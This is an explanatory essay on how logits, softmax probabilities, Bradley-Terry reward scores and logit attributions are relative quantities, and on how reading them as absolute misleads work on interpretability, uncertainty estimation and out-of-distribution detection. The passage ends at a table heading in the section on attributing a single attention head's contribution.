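# Relative quantities mistaken for absolute ones in interpretability and reward modeling

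## What makes a quantity relative

A relative quantity is a number that is meaningful only in comparison with another number. Height above sea level is an everyday example. A 3,000-metre summit would be listed at 2,000 metres if surveyors measured from a plateau one kilometre up, but the mountain would be the same. Many of the numbers researchers use to study and train AI models are also relative. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and only the gaps between the scores affect how likely each word is. The scores from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score another model's answers, are relative in the same way.

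Interpretability and reward modeling both depend heavily on relative quantities. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network and which parts of it produce a given behaviour. Reward modeling turns people's judgements into a score that training can then increase. In either field, a researcher who reads a relative number as an absolute amount can reach a conclusion that no longer holds under a different reference point, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

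### Scores, softmax and the free constant

A language model takes in a text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first condenses the text into a list of numbers, the final hidden state $h$. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary it also holds a learned list of the same length, the output embedding $w_i$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's raw score, its logit: $l_i = w_i \cdot h$. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total:

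$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

The results are positive and sum to one. Training lowers the loss $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that really did come next.

Take three options with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now take logits 102, 101 and 100. The exponentials are enormous, but each is exactly $\exp(100)$ times what it was, and so is the total. The probabilities are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The proof for any constant $c$ is one line:

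$$\frac{\exp(l_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j + c)} = \frac{\exp(c)\,\exp(l_i)}{\exp(c)\sum_j \exp(l_j)} = p_i$$

This property is called shift invariance. The probabilities do determine the difference between any two logits, because $\log(p_i/p_j) = l_i - l_j$. A gap of 1 always makes one option about 2.72 times as probable as the other. The scale therefore has a meaningful unit but an arbitrary zero. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

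The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to get scores out of comparisons, has the same structure. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use it to rank pieces of student work when teachers only ever say which of two is better. Each item has a hidden score $\theta$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

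$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp(\theta_i)}{\exp(\theta_i) + \exp(\theta_j)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_i - \theta_j))}$$

This is softmax with two options, so the same cancellation applies. Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If one set of scores fits the comparisons, infinitely many others fit equally well, and collecting more comparisons won't distinguish them. Statisticians say that such scores are not identified.

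Anyone who fits the model therefore needs an extra rule to choose one set of scores. Jayasinghe and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero. This rule is called centering, which means subtracting the average, and it turns both (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) into (1, 0, −1). It is a convention, since the comparisons give no reason to prefer it to other rules. One could instead set a chosen option's score to zero, or subtract the logarithm of the softmax total, which turns logits into log-probabilities. A score of zero means "average for this set" under the first rule, "level with the chosen option" under the second, and "certain" under the third.

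Centring does have a practical use, because people without access to a model's internals can often recover its centred logits but not its raw ones. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that companies selling access to a language model usually return log-probabilities. For the three options above, these are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Subtracting their average gives the centred logits (1, 0, −1), but there is no way to tell from them whether the model computed 2 or 102 for the first option.

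The constant doesn't affect ordinary training either. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how softmax classifiers learn, drops the mean logit from its equations as "dynamically irrelevant". Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) apply the same fact to language models in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*. The mean logit equals the mean output embedding multiplied by $h$, so subtracting the mean embedding from every embedding sets the mean logit to zero for every text. This doesn't change the probabilities, the loss, its gradients or the spread of the logits around their mean.

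### Three kinds of relative quantity

A quantity can be relative in more than one way. Logits and Bradley-Terry scores are relative because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so those probabilities determine only the differences between them.

Shares of a fixed total are relative for another reason, which is that each share depends on the others. Softmax probabilities are shares, and so are attention weights, which divide a total of one among the earlier positions in a text. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, raising the third logit from 0 to 3 increases the total of the exponentials from 11.107 to 30.193. The first option's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.245, though its own logit is still 2. The value 0.245 is fully determined, but it would be a mistake to explain the fall by something that happened to the first option. The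 ratio between the first two options' probabilities is 2.72 before and after, so the change was in the third option relative to the other two.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2, 1 and 3 give the same probabilities as −1, −2 and 0. A change from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, 1 and 3 can therefore be described as a rise of 3 in the third logit or as a drop of 3 in the first two. Both descriptions fit the model's behaviour, which shows only that the third logit rose by 3 relative to each of the others.

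Other quantities are relative because they are differences or ratios measured against a chosen baseline. Suppose a full model scores 4 on some measure of a behaviour, and a small part of the model, running alone, scores 3. If the baseline is total failure, scored as 0, the part recovers 75% of the behaviour. If the baseline is a damaged model that still scores 2, the part recovers (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 50%. Both percentages are correct, but each is incomplete unless the baseline is stated.

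### A test for claims about numbers

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning did. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone can measure human sensation, and after seven years its 19 members still disagreed, mostly about what "measurement" means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to sort scales by asking what one can do to the numbers without spoiling them for their purpose. Four types came out:

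- On a nominal scale the numbers are labels, like those on football shirts, and any one-to-one relabelling will do.
- On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any transformation that keeps the order will do.
- On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, one may multiply by a positive constant and add another. The zero point is a convention.
- On a ratio scale, such as length, one may only multiply by a positive constant, as in going from inches to feet.

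Calling one temperature twice another is meaningless on an interval scale. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, turns the classification into a test of sentences. A numerical claim has empirical meaning only if it stays true, or stays false, under every transformation that the measurement permits. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" passes this test, but "The mass of the sun is greater than $10^6$" fails because its truth depends on an unstated unit. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add the absolute scale, which permits no change to the numbers, and give counting the people in a room as an example.

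Scores that enter a softmax fit none of Stevens's four scale types. Stevens assumed that the values on any scale can be multiplied by a positive constant, but multiplying logits changes the probabilities. The only change that preserves them is adding the same constant to every score. Measurement theorists call this a difference scale. More claims are meaningful on it than on the Celsius scale, because "A's logit is 1 higher than B's" needs no unit.

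The table applies the test to four sentences that are all true when the scores are A = 3, B = 1.5, C = 2 and D = 1. If the evidence is only a ranking, any change that preserves the order is permitted. The last column shows the result of one such change, taking logarithms.

| Sentence | After adding 100 | After taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| A scores higher than B | true | true |
| A scores 3 | false (103) | false (1.10) |
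| A scores twice B | false (103 against 101.5) | false (1.10 against 0.41) |
| A beats B by more than C beats D | true (1.5 against 1) | false (0.69 against 0.69) |

The adding column is the one that applies to Bradley-Terry scores, so the first and last sentences still hold. The last sentence also corresponds directly to behaviour, with a judge preferring A to B 82% of the time and C to D 73% of the time.

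However, the constant has to be the same for every score in the comparison. If A and B answer one question, C and D answer another, and each question can have its own constant, we can still compare the gap between A and B with the gap between C and D, because each constant cancels within its own pair. But whether A scores higher than C depends on the two constants. This applies to reward scores, whose constant may differ from prompt to prompt.

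The test applies only to conclusions. Suppes and Zinnes note that the steps of a calculation may use relations with no counterpart in the world, as long as the conclusion is sound. Averaging raw logits while computing a difference therefore does no harm. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, Dimensional Analysis*, argues that any unambiguous claim that fails the test can be restated so that it passes, by writing out the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. For example, "A scores 3" becomes "A scores 3 more than the average of these ten answers", whose truth doesn't depend on the zero point.

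The test does not flag shares. Suppes lists probability among the quantities that permit no transformation at all, so "the first option has probability 0.245" passes. The error is in the causal claim that tends to follow, and to check that claim, one has to ask what else in the total changed.

### The network does compute one number

One could object that logits differ from the Bradley-Terry scores of essays, which it makes sense to call undetermined because they are hidden. Anyone with the network's weights can run it and read off whether a logit is 2 or 102. On this view, the shift is a fact about the network, and shift invariance is no reason to ignore it.

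The shift can still affect training, because computers store numbers with limited precision and large numbers lose more to rounding. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first option should get a probability of 0.142, but if rounding turns 128.5 into 128, it gets 0.091. If every logit is shifted down by 128, the same hardware stores the resulting 0.5 and 0 exactly. To see whether this matters, they trained small language models, with 16 million to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates (the size of each training step). The unmodified models were the first to break down as the rate rose. For the largest models with separate input and output embeddings, a measure of how badly high learning rates hurt the final loss was 0.412 without intervention and 0.061 with centred embeddings. That difference is not small, but they warn against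 reading much into small differences between methods, since breakdowns are partly a matter of chance.

Some training recipes are sensitive to a shift in the logits. A common addition called z-loss penalises the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, usually with a weight of 0.0001. The penalty is about 0.0006 for logits 2, 1 and 0 and about 1.05 for 102, 101 and 100, although the ordinary loss is the same for both sets. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that centering preserves the ordinary loss but changes the path by which z-loss acts on the network. In the Gemma 2 models, a shift can change the probabilities themselves, because the models smoothly squash each logit into the range from −30 to 30 before the softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 barely change, whereas 102, 101 and 100 all land just below 30 and end up with about a third of the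 probability each. In these models, only the squashed logits, which go straight into the softmax, are shift-invariant.

The shift can even carry information about the input. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from a classifier's logits. It finds that offsets to the logits reflect contrast and sharpness, and that brightening an image shifts the logits of a robust classifier (one trained to withstand small input changes meant to fool it). The classification task doesn't require this, and the paper attributes it to a bias in the training procedure.

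The objection is right that the shift is real, but wrong about what the shift is evidence for. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider how much two language models can differ internally if they give identical outputs on every input. One way softmax models can differ is by having the same vector $c$ added to every output embedding. This changes each logit by $c \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. The change is equal across tokens but varies from text to text, so the modified model gives the same probabilities as the original for every text. Yet if the original's logit for "Paris" goes up when a text mentions France, a suitable $c$ makes the modified model's logit go down. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses the same freedom to give logit gradients arbitrary structure.

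"This network computes a logit of 2 for Paris" is a claim about one set of weights, and it is true or false of those weights. Because the twins make the same predictions, a claim about what the network predicts, such as "This network favours Paris by 2", must be true of both or false of both. Lee and Kondor write that working with a single fixed checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) does not make its coordinates intrinsic to the information it represents.

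What counts as undetermined depends on what the investigator can do. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) defines an equivalence class as the set of hypotheses that an investigator cannot tell apart through their interactions with the model. Its example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, the twin networks belong to one class for someone who sees only their probabilities, but to two for someone who can inspect their weights. An engineer worried about rounding has to look at the raw logits. A researcher asking what information an image classifier's logits contain can cite the shift as evidence that they contain information about contrast. The shift is not evidence that contrast affects the classification, because the softmax cancels it.

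### Interpretability defined by symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions of interpretability provide no way to test for it. They propose a definition based on symmetries, following Felix Klein, who in the nineteenth century classified geometries by the transformations that leave their properties unchanged. Under their definition, a model is interpretable for a given user if it meets four conditions. The user must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model must keep only the input information that its task needs. Its variables must mean what the user's words mean, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for a person. And it must have a form that the user can reason about, such as a linear one for a user who thinks in linear terms. They respond to the objection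 that symmetries may not be enough by saying that researchers can add more symmetries to the framework as they find them.

Joshi and colleagues agree that when an explanation changes between two internal descriptions of a model that produce the same behaviour, the change comes from the interpreter's choice of description. But they would rather state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They also argue that the proposal does not spell out how breaking a symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. And they argue that favouring symmetries that suit human understanding could lead researchers to search only where it is easiest, and so miss structure that matters to the model's behaviour but respects none of those symmetries.

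The first difficulty is a valid objection to the four conditions, which are very general. It is a weaker objection to narrow symmetries like the ones in this section, where the steps that lead to failure are few enough to write down. Lee and Kondor give an example using probes, small classifiers that researchers train on hidden states to detect some property. They changed the coordinates of the hidden states without losing information. Probes built from all quadratic terms carried over to the new coordinates and matched their old scores to machine precision, but probes limited to a few of those terms failed. A researcher with only the sparse probe would report that the property is present in one model and absent from an equivalent one.

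Still, using raw logits is often harmless. They correctly rank the possible next tokens of one text, because the constant $c \cdot h$ is the same for every token and so the order matches that of the probabilities. Comparing a single token's logit across two texts can mislead, because $c \cdot h$ can differ between them.

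## Softmax probability as a measure of confidence

Unlike raw logits, softmax probabilities don't change when a constant is added to every logit, so a probability of 0.99 in one text is comparable with 0.99 in another. But each probability is still a share of a total, and people often misread it as a measure of how sure the model is or how good its evidence is.

If a two-class classifier gives one class a probability of 99%, that class's logit is about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) higher than the other's, whatever the two logits' absolute values. Adding a third class with the same logit as the leader would lower the 99% to just under 50%, even if the first two logits stayed the same. A confidence of 99% therefore means that the class scored far higher than the listed alternatives. It doesn't show that the input strongly supports that class, because the probabilities must sum to one even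 when every class fits poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. The classifier may confidently choose "cat" if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers would like a deployed model to flag out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that treats an input as out-of-distribution when its highest softmax probability is low. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can fail. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a photograph from that set and 0.99 to a picture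 of a house number.

A classifier's confidence can rise as its input moves away from the training data. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear functions of the input pixels. The logits of such a network change linearly once the input is far enough out in a fixed direction, so the gap between the top two logits usually keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%.

A threshold on confidence still detects many unfamiliar inputs. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Liu and colleagues gave the familiar image higher confidence in about 91% of familiar-unfamiliar pairs (a measure called AUROC, on which guessing scores 50%). However, a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues report that plain softmax confidence remains competitive with many newer detectors, but they object to the whole approach.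 Low confidence reflects uncertainty about which label to assign, so an ambiguous photograph of a known animal gets a low score, while a strange object with one decisive feature gets a high one. They argue that larger models and more data don't solve the problem, because training a network only to tell its own classes apart doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

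Recent language models show the same gap between confidence and quality. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examines the first token of a model's answers to school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B model gives its top-ranked first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth-ranked about 0.0000003. When forced to start with the less likely tokens, the model solved nearly as many problems. The 0.995 reflects a strong preference for how to begin, but has almost no bearing on whether the answer will be right.

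### Probabilities over a few permitted answers

In many evaluations, the evaluator gives a language model a multiple-choice question and records the probability of each answer letter as the first token of the reply. The model's probability is spread over every token in the vocabulary, including those that aren't answer letters. Suppose A has probability 0.02, B has 0.01, and the remaining 0.97 goes to openings such as "Sure" or "I". The evaluator keeps only the two letters and divides each probability by their total of 0.03, which gives A 67% and B 33%. A model with A at 0.64 and B at 0.32 would get the same percentages.

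The figures are correct as conditional probabilities. If the model opens with one of the two letters, it picks A two times in three. But they don't show how often the model would open with either letter, which is 3% of the time in one case and 96% in the other. Reporting the two letters' combined probability next to the percentages removes the ambiguity.

Current practice can add further assumptions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which has models simulate survey answers from different countries, requests the 20 most likely first tokens and keeps those that are valid letters. It spreads the probability outside the top 20 evenly over the missing letters, capping each at the probability of the least likely letter that did appear. If A and B again have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, C and D are missing, and 0.01 of the probability is outside the top 20,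 then C and D get 0.005 each. The final answer is 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, although the true probabilities of C and D could be far smaller. If no letter is usable, the procedure assigns equal probabilities to all options, so a flat result can come from a model that gives the options equal probability or from one that would probably have written something other than a letter.

Some answers can't be told apart by their first token. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) asks models to choose among seven stances. In the Qwen and Llama tokenizers, "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" both begin with the token "Strongly", so these opposite stances have the same first-token probability.

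### First tokens and written answers

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the letter a model ranks highest as its first token differs from the answer it goes on to write. The study put 414 survey questions on public issues to six chat models, ten times each with the options shuffled, and used a trained classifier, 99% accurate on test data, to read the choice from the written reply. The top-ranked letter and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B, the smallest of its family, and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explain part of the disagreement, since the 7B model declined to answer about half the questions, but a considerable share of it had nothing to do with safety. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it contained a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the 70B model's top-ranked letter was C about 85% of the time, while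 its written answers were spread more evenly.

A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), measured how this affects accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
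| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma usually began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letters' probabilities were compared at a position where the model usually didn't put a letter. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the last row shows that the problem nearly disappears when a model reliably starts its reply with a letter.

The renormalized probabilities can still be informative when some other token outranks all the answer letters. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's top-ranked first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Picking the most probable letter still gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

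Their remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and read the probabilities after it. The share of valid first tokens rose to 99.3% and accuracy to 68.4%, while a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.206 to 0.129. The remedy was less effective on Phi-4-14B, where the share of valid first tokens rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

*MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, found no significant difference in accuracy between the generated token and the highest-probability letter on 100 items. This suggests that random sampling had little effect on accuracy. But both answers come from the same position in the reply, so the result doesn't show whether a longer written answer would agree with them.

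### The claim that logits keep the lost evidence

Softmax probabilities are only shares, so a low one may come from ignorance or from knowing several good answers. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama 2 model to name a US president, and its most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many names are correct. When they asked about the future of the universe, where they say the model knows a single hypothesis, the probability was very high. They argue that raw logits measure ignorance because their overall level, which softmax discards, reflects how much the model knows.

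Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits at a position and treats them as amounts of evidence $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, with total $\alpha_0$. A later version by Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, explicitly applies the ReLU function, which turns negative logits into zero. The amounts become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Two scores follow:

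$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\big), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. AU (aleatoric uncertainty) is meant to capture how evenly matched the options are, and EU (epistemic uncertainty) the model's lack of knowledge. High AU with low EU is supposed to indicate that the model has learned more than one answer. When all $K$ logits are positive, EU reduces to $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is their average.

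Ma and colleagues note that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28. The table applies their formulas, with ReLU, to both pairs and to two more shifted versions.

| Logits | Probabilities | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 and 18 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| 30 and 28 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.033 |
| −10 and −12 | 0.88 and 0.12 | undefined | 1 |

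The model's output is identical in every row, yet EU ranges from near its minimum to its maximum. AU also depends on the level of the logits. With logits of 20 and 18, it is close to its two-option ceiling of 0.69, because the formula treats the options' probabilities as 53% and 47%, while the model's are 88% and 12%.

Adding the same constant in every text would preserve the order of the EU scores, so a user could compensate by moving the threshold. But a change to the output embeddings can add a different amount in each text, as with the twin networks described earlier, and so change the order. Two models with identical output probabilities can therefore differ in which questions their EU scores mark as outside their knowledge.

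The 53% comes from dividing a logit by the sum of the logits. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) use only this division, not softmax, to compare models with the judgements of 100 people on ambiguous language questions. They avoid softmax because, they argue, it can alter the entropy of the original scores. But raw logits have no entropy until some rule turns them into probabilities, and the result of dividing by their sum depends on their overall level. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 become 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, while 102, 101 and 100 all become roughly 0.33. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for both sets.

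As a check, they reran one analysis with softmax at temperature 10, which divides every logit by 10 first, and reached the same conclusions. Softmax removes the dependence on the overall level of the logits, but this temperature still flattens the distribution, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 become probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Neither version gives the distribution the model samples from at the ordinary temperature of 1. Their finding that written reasoning determines the top answer is unaffected, because all of these rules preserve the order of the options.

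### Whether the level reflects knowledge

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits but keeps the differences between them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it loses one number per position and keeps 99,999 differences. These differences contain much of the information needed to tell whether a model has learned several answers or none. A model that has learned three answers can give each about a third of the probability, while one that has learned none may spread it over thousands of tokens.

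The weak point in Ma and colleagues' argument is the inference from the overall level of the logits to how much the model knows. They expect higher logits for a question that appeared 3,000 times in training than for one that appeared 3 times. To show that training works this way, they split the ordinary loss into a term from evidential learning, which depends on the level, and a remainder, which they interpret as a penalty on large logits. With logits of 20 and 18 and the first option correct, the evidential term is 0.644 and the remainder is −0.517. With logits of 30 and 28, they are 0.660 and −0.533. Both pairs add up to 0.127. The remainder cancels the level's effect on the evidential term, so the split does not show that training favors one level over another.

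They also offer a theorem that the sum of the top $K$ logits grows with each training step. In the proof, a step raises the correct token's logit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability and $\eta$ the step size, and lowers every other logit by $\eta$ times that token's probability. These changes sum to zero over the whole vocabulary. If the correct token is among the top $K$, their total rises by $\eta$ times the probability outside the top $K$. The gap between the top $K$ logits and the rest therefore grows, and softmax preserves that gap.

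A researcher can center the logits before using them. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which studies instability during a model's reasoning, measures changes in logits only after projecting out their mean.

One reply is that real training contains more than the ordinary loss. Weight decay, for instance, continually shrinks a network's weights. Adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't affect the loss, but the sum of the squared weights is smallest when the embeddings average to zero. Where the output layer has its own weights and training uses plain gradient descent, weight decay therefore pulls the mean logit toward zero in every text. (Adaptive optimizers, which rescale each weight's step separately, can disturb this.) Z-loss, the penalty introduced earlier, acts on the level directly:

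$$\text{loss} = -\log p_t + \lambda \Big(\log \sum_j \exp(l_j)\Big)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The second is smallest when the log of the softmax denominator is zero, where each logit equals its log-probability.

Both mechanisms tie the level to the same value for every text, whether or not the model knows the answer. If z-loss worked perfectly, no logit would be above zero, ReLU would set them all to zero, and EU would be 1 for every token. In practice the weight $\lambda$ is tiny and the level still varies. That variation might reflect the model's knowledge, but it might equally reflect something else, like the contrast and sharpness in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*.

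The experiments support LogTokU better than the theory does. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it separated right from wrong answers by Llama 2 13B with an AUROC of 79.8%, against 72.5% for entropy and 68.4% for probability. Its lead was smaller, at 69.1% against 68.8%, when the score averaged all tokens in the answer instead of the 25 least reliable. It was also smaller, at 61.9% against 59.0%, when correctness was judged by a language model instead of a text-similarity score, and for Llama 2 70B a method based on repeated sampling matched LogTokU.

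These results suggest that the score is useful on this benchmark. They don't show that the overall level of the logits is the reason, because the values of the top logits also depend on the gaps between logits. Comparing the score with the same score computed from centered logits would settle the question, but the published comparisons are only with probability, entropy and sampling methods.

*INSIGHT* (2025) still adopts the claim, for robots that must decide when to ask for help. Cui and colleagues apply the method to models whose logits aren't public by training a small proxy model on the hidden model's written answers and reading the proxy's logits. They report an AUROC 18.2% better on average than the strongest competing method. Yet Ma and colleagues warn that LogTokU doesn't work on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, because distillation loses the strength of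 evidence. Text sampled from a model contains no information about its logit level, so the hidden model's level can't be what makes the proxy's score predictive.

### Energy scores and input density

Detectors of unfamiliar images provide better evidence that the level matters. Liu and colleagues propose the energy score, which at temperature 1 is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i \exp(l_i)$$

Lower energy is supposed to indicate a more familiar input. Adding $c$ to every logit lowers the energy by $c$, so energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The logarithm of the softmax confidence is the energy plus the largest logit, so adding $c$ to every logit leaves it unchanged. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number had nearly equal confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

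Replacing confidence with energy cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed the 95% threshold from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six image sets. Like LogTokU, energy also depends on the gaps between logits. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a logit 11 above the other nine gives a confidence of 99.98%, and a logit 7 above gives 99.2%. Even if the mean logit is zero in both cases, the energies are about −9.9 and −6.3. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from differences between logits that softmax preserves but that are hard to see from the highest probability alone.

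The theoretical argument for energy is that it follows the density of the training data, meaning how common inputs of that kind are. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, shows that if the log density equals $-E(x)$ minus a constant, then the log confidence is the largest logit minus the log density, minus the same constant, and so doesn't track density. The algebra is right, but ordinary classifier training does nothing to make the assumption true. Its loss is the energy of the correct class minus the overall energy, and adding the same number to all of an input's logits shifts both energies equally, which leaves the loss unchanged.

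*TriScore* (2026) partly solves the problem by subtracting each class's average logit over familiar inputs before computing the energy. According to the paper, some classes have high logits on all familiar data, so raw energy reflects the classifier's general tendencies as well as evidence about the input. The subtraction removes any constant added to the logits for every input, but not a shift specific to one input.

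Training can also give the overall level of the logits a meaning. In joint energy-based models, $\exp(l_y)$ is proportional to the joint probability of input $x$ and label $y$. Its sum over labels is then proportional to the density of $x$, and training raises that density on real data as well as fitting the labels. Adding the same constant to the logits for all inputs still has no effect, but raising the level for only one input changes the modelled density, so the data determine differences in level between inputs. Liu and colleagues note that this training is hard and can be unstable because it has to estimate a density over the entire input space.

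Their own, less demanding alternative is to fine-tune the classifier to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to a large collection of outliers. After fine-tuning, 3.3% of unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar, compared with 8.5% for an earlier method that also trains on outliers. The absolute energy level now has a meaning because the classifier was trained on images labeled as familiar or outliers. How well that meaning carries over to new inputs depends on how much they resemble the training outliers.

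Even a well-fitted density is an imperfect measure of how familiar an input is. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that generative models, which learn densities directly, sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

The Dirichlet idea can work for language models if the training data constrain the total evidence. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) starts with a slow teacher that classifies each text many times, using different prompts or sampled weights, and trains a student model to reproduce the whole spread of the teacher's answers in one pass. Evidence of 2 and 2 predicts the same 50-50 average as 20 and 20 but much more disagreement among the teacher's answers, so the student can learn from the training data which fits better. The student also computes its probabilities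 from the evidence totals instead of softmax, so adding a constant to its logits changes its predictions.

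## Reading and attributing single logits

Interpretability researchers often prefer logits to probabilities because a logit is a sum with one term for each part of the network, so they can calculate how much each part contributed to the score for a token such as "Paris". But the sum includes an arbitrary constant that softmax cancels, and each part's contribution can include some of that constant.

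### Dividing a logit among components

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a running internal state at each position in a text. Its components read this state and add their outputs to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. The final hidden state $h$ is therefore a sum of component outputs $c_k$ (counting the token's initial embedding as one of them), and the logit of token $i$ splits in the same way:

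$$l_i = w_i \cdot h = \sum_k w_i \cdot c_k$$

The term $w_i \cdot c_k$ is component $k$'s direct logit attribution for token $i$. Interpretability papers usually call the output embedding $w_i$ the token's unembedding vector. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct logit attribution as a way to find which components write the correct answer into the running state.

Real models divide the final state by the spread of its entries before multiplying it by $w_i$. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) treats this divisor as a constant, a simplification the split needs for the credits to add up. A component's credit then depends partly on the other components. If another component doubled the spread, a head's credit would halve even though its own output was the same.

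The method also covers only direct effects. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later layers that use its output. The indirect effect can be larger. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. They found features (internal patterns with a recognisable meaning) that represent the planned word. Switching these off lowered the probability of the correct article, mainly when it was "an". The effect was much weaker when they froze all other features, leaving only the direct route, so a direct attribution for "an" would have missed most of what the accountant features do.

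### One head, six numbers

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and a head adds 2 to the logit of A, 3 to B and 1 to C. The table gives the head's credit for A under different baselines.

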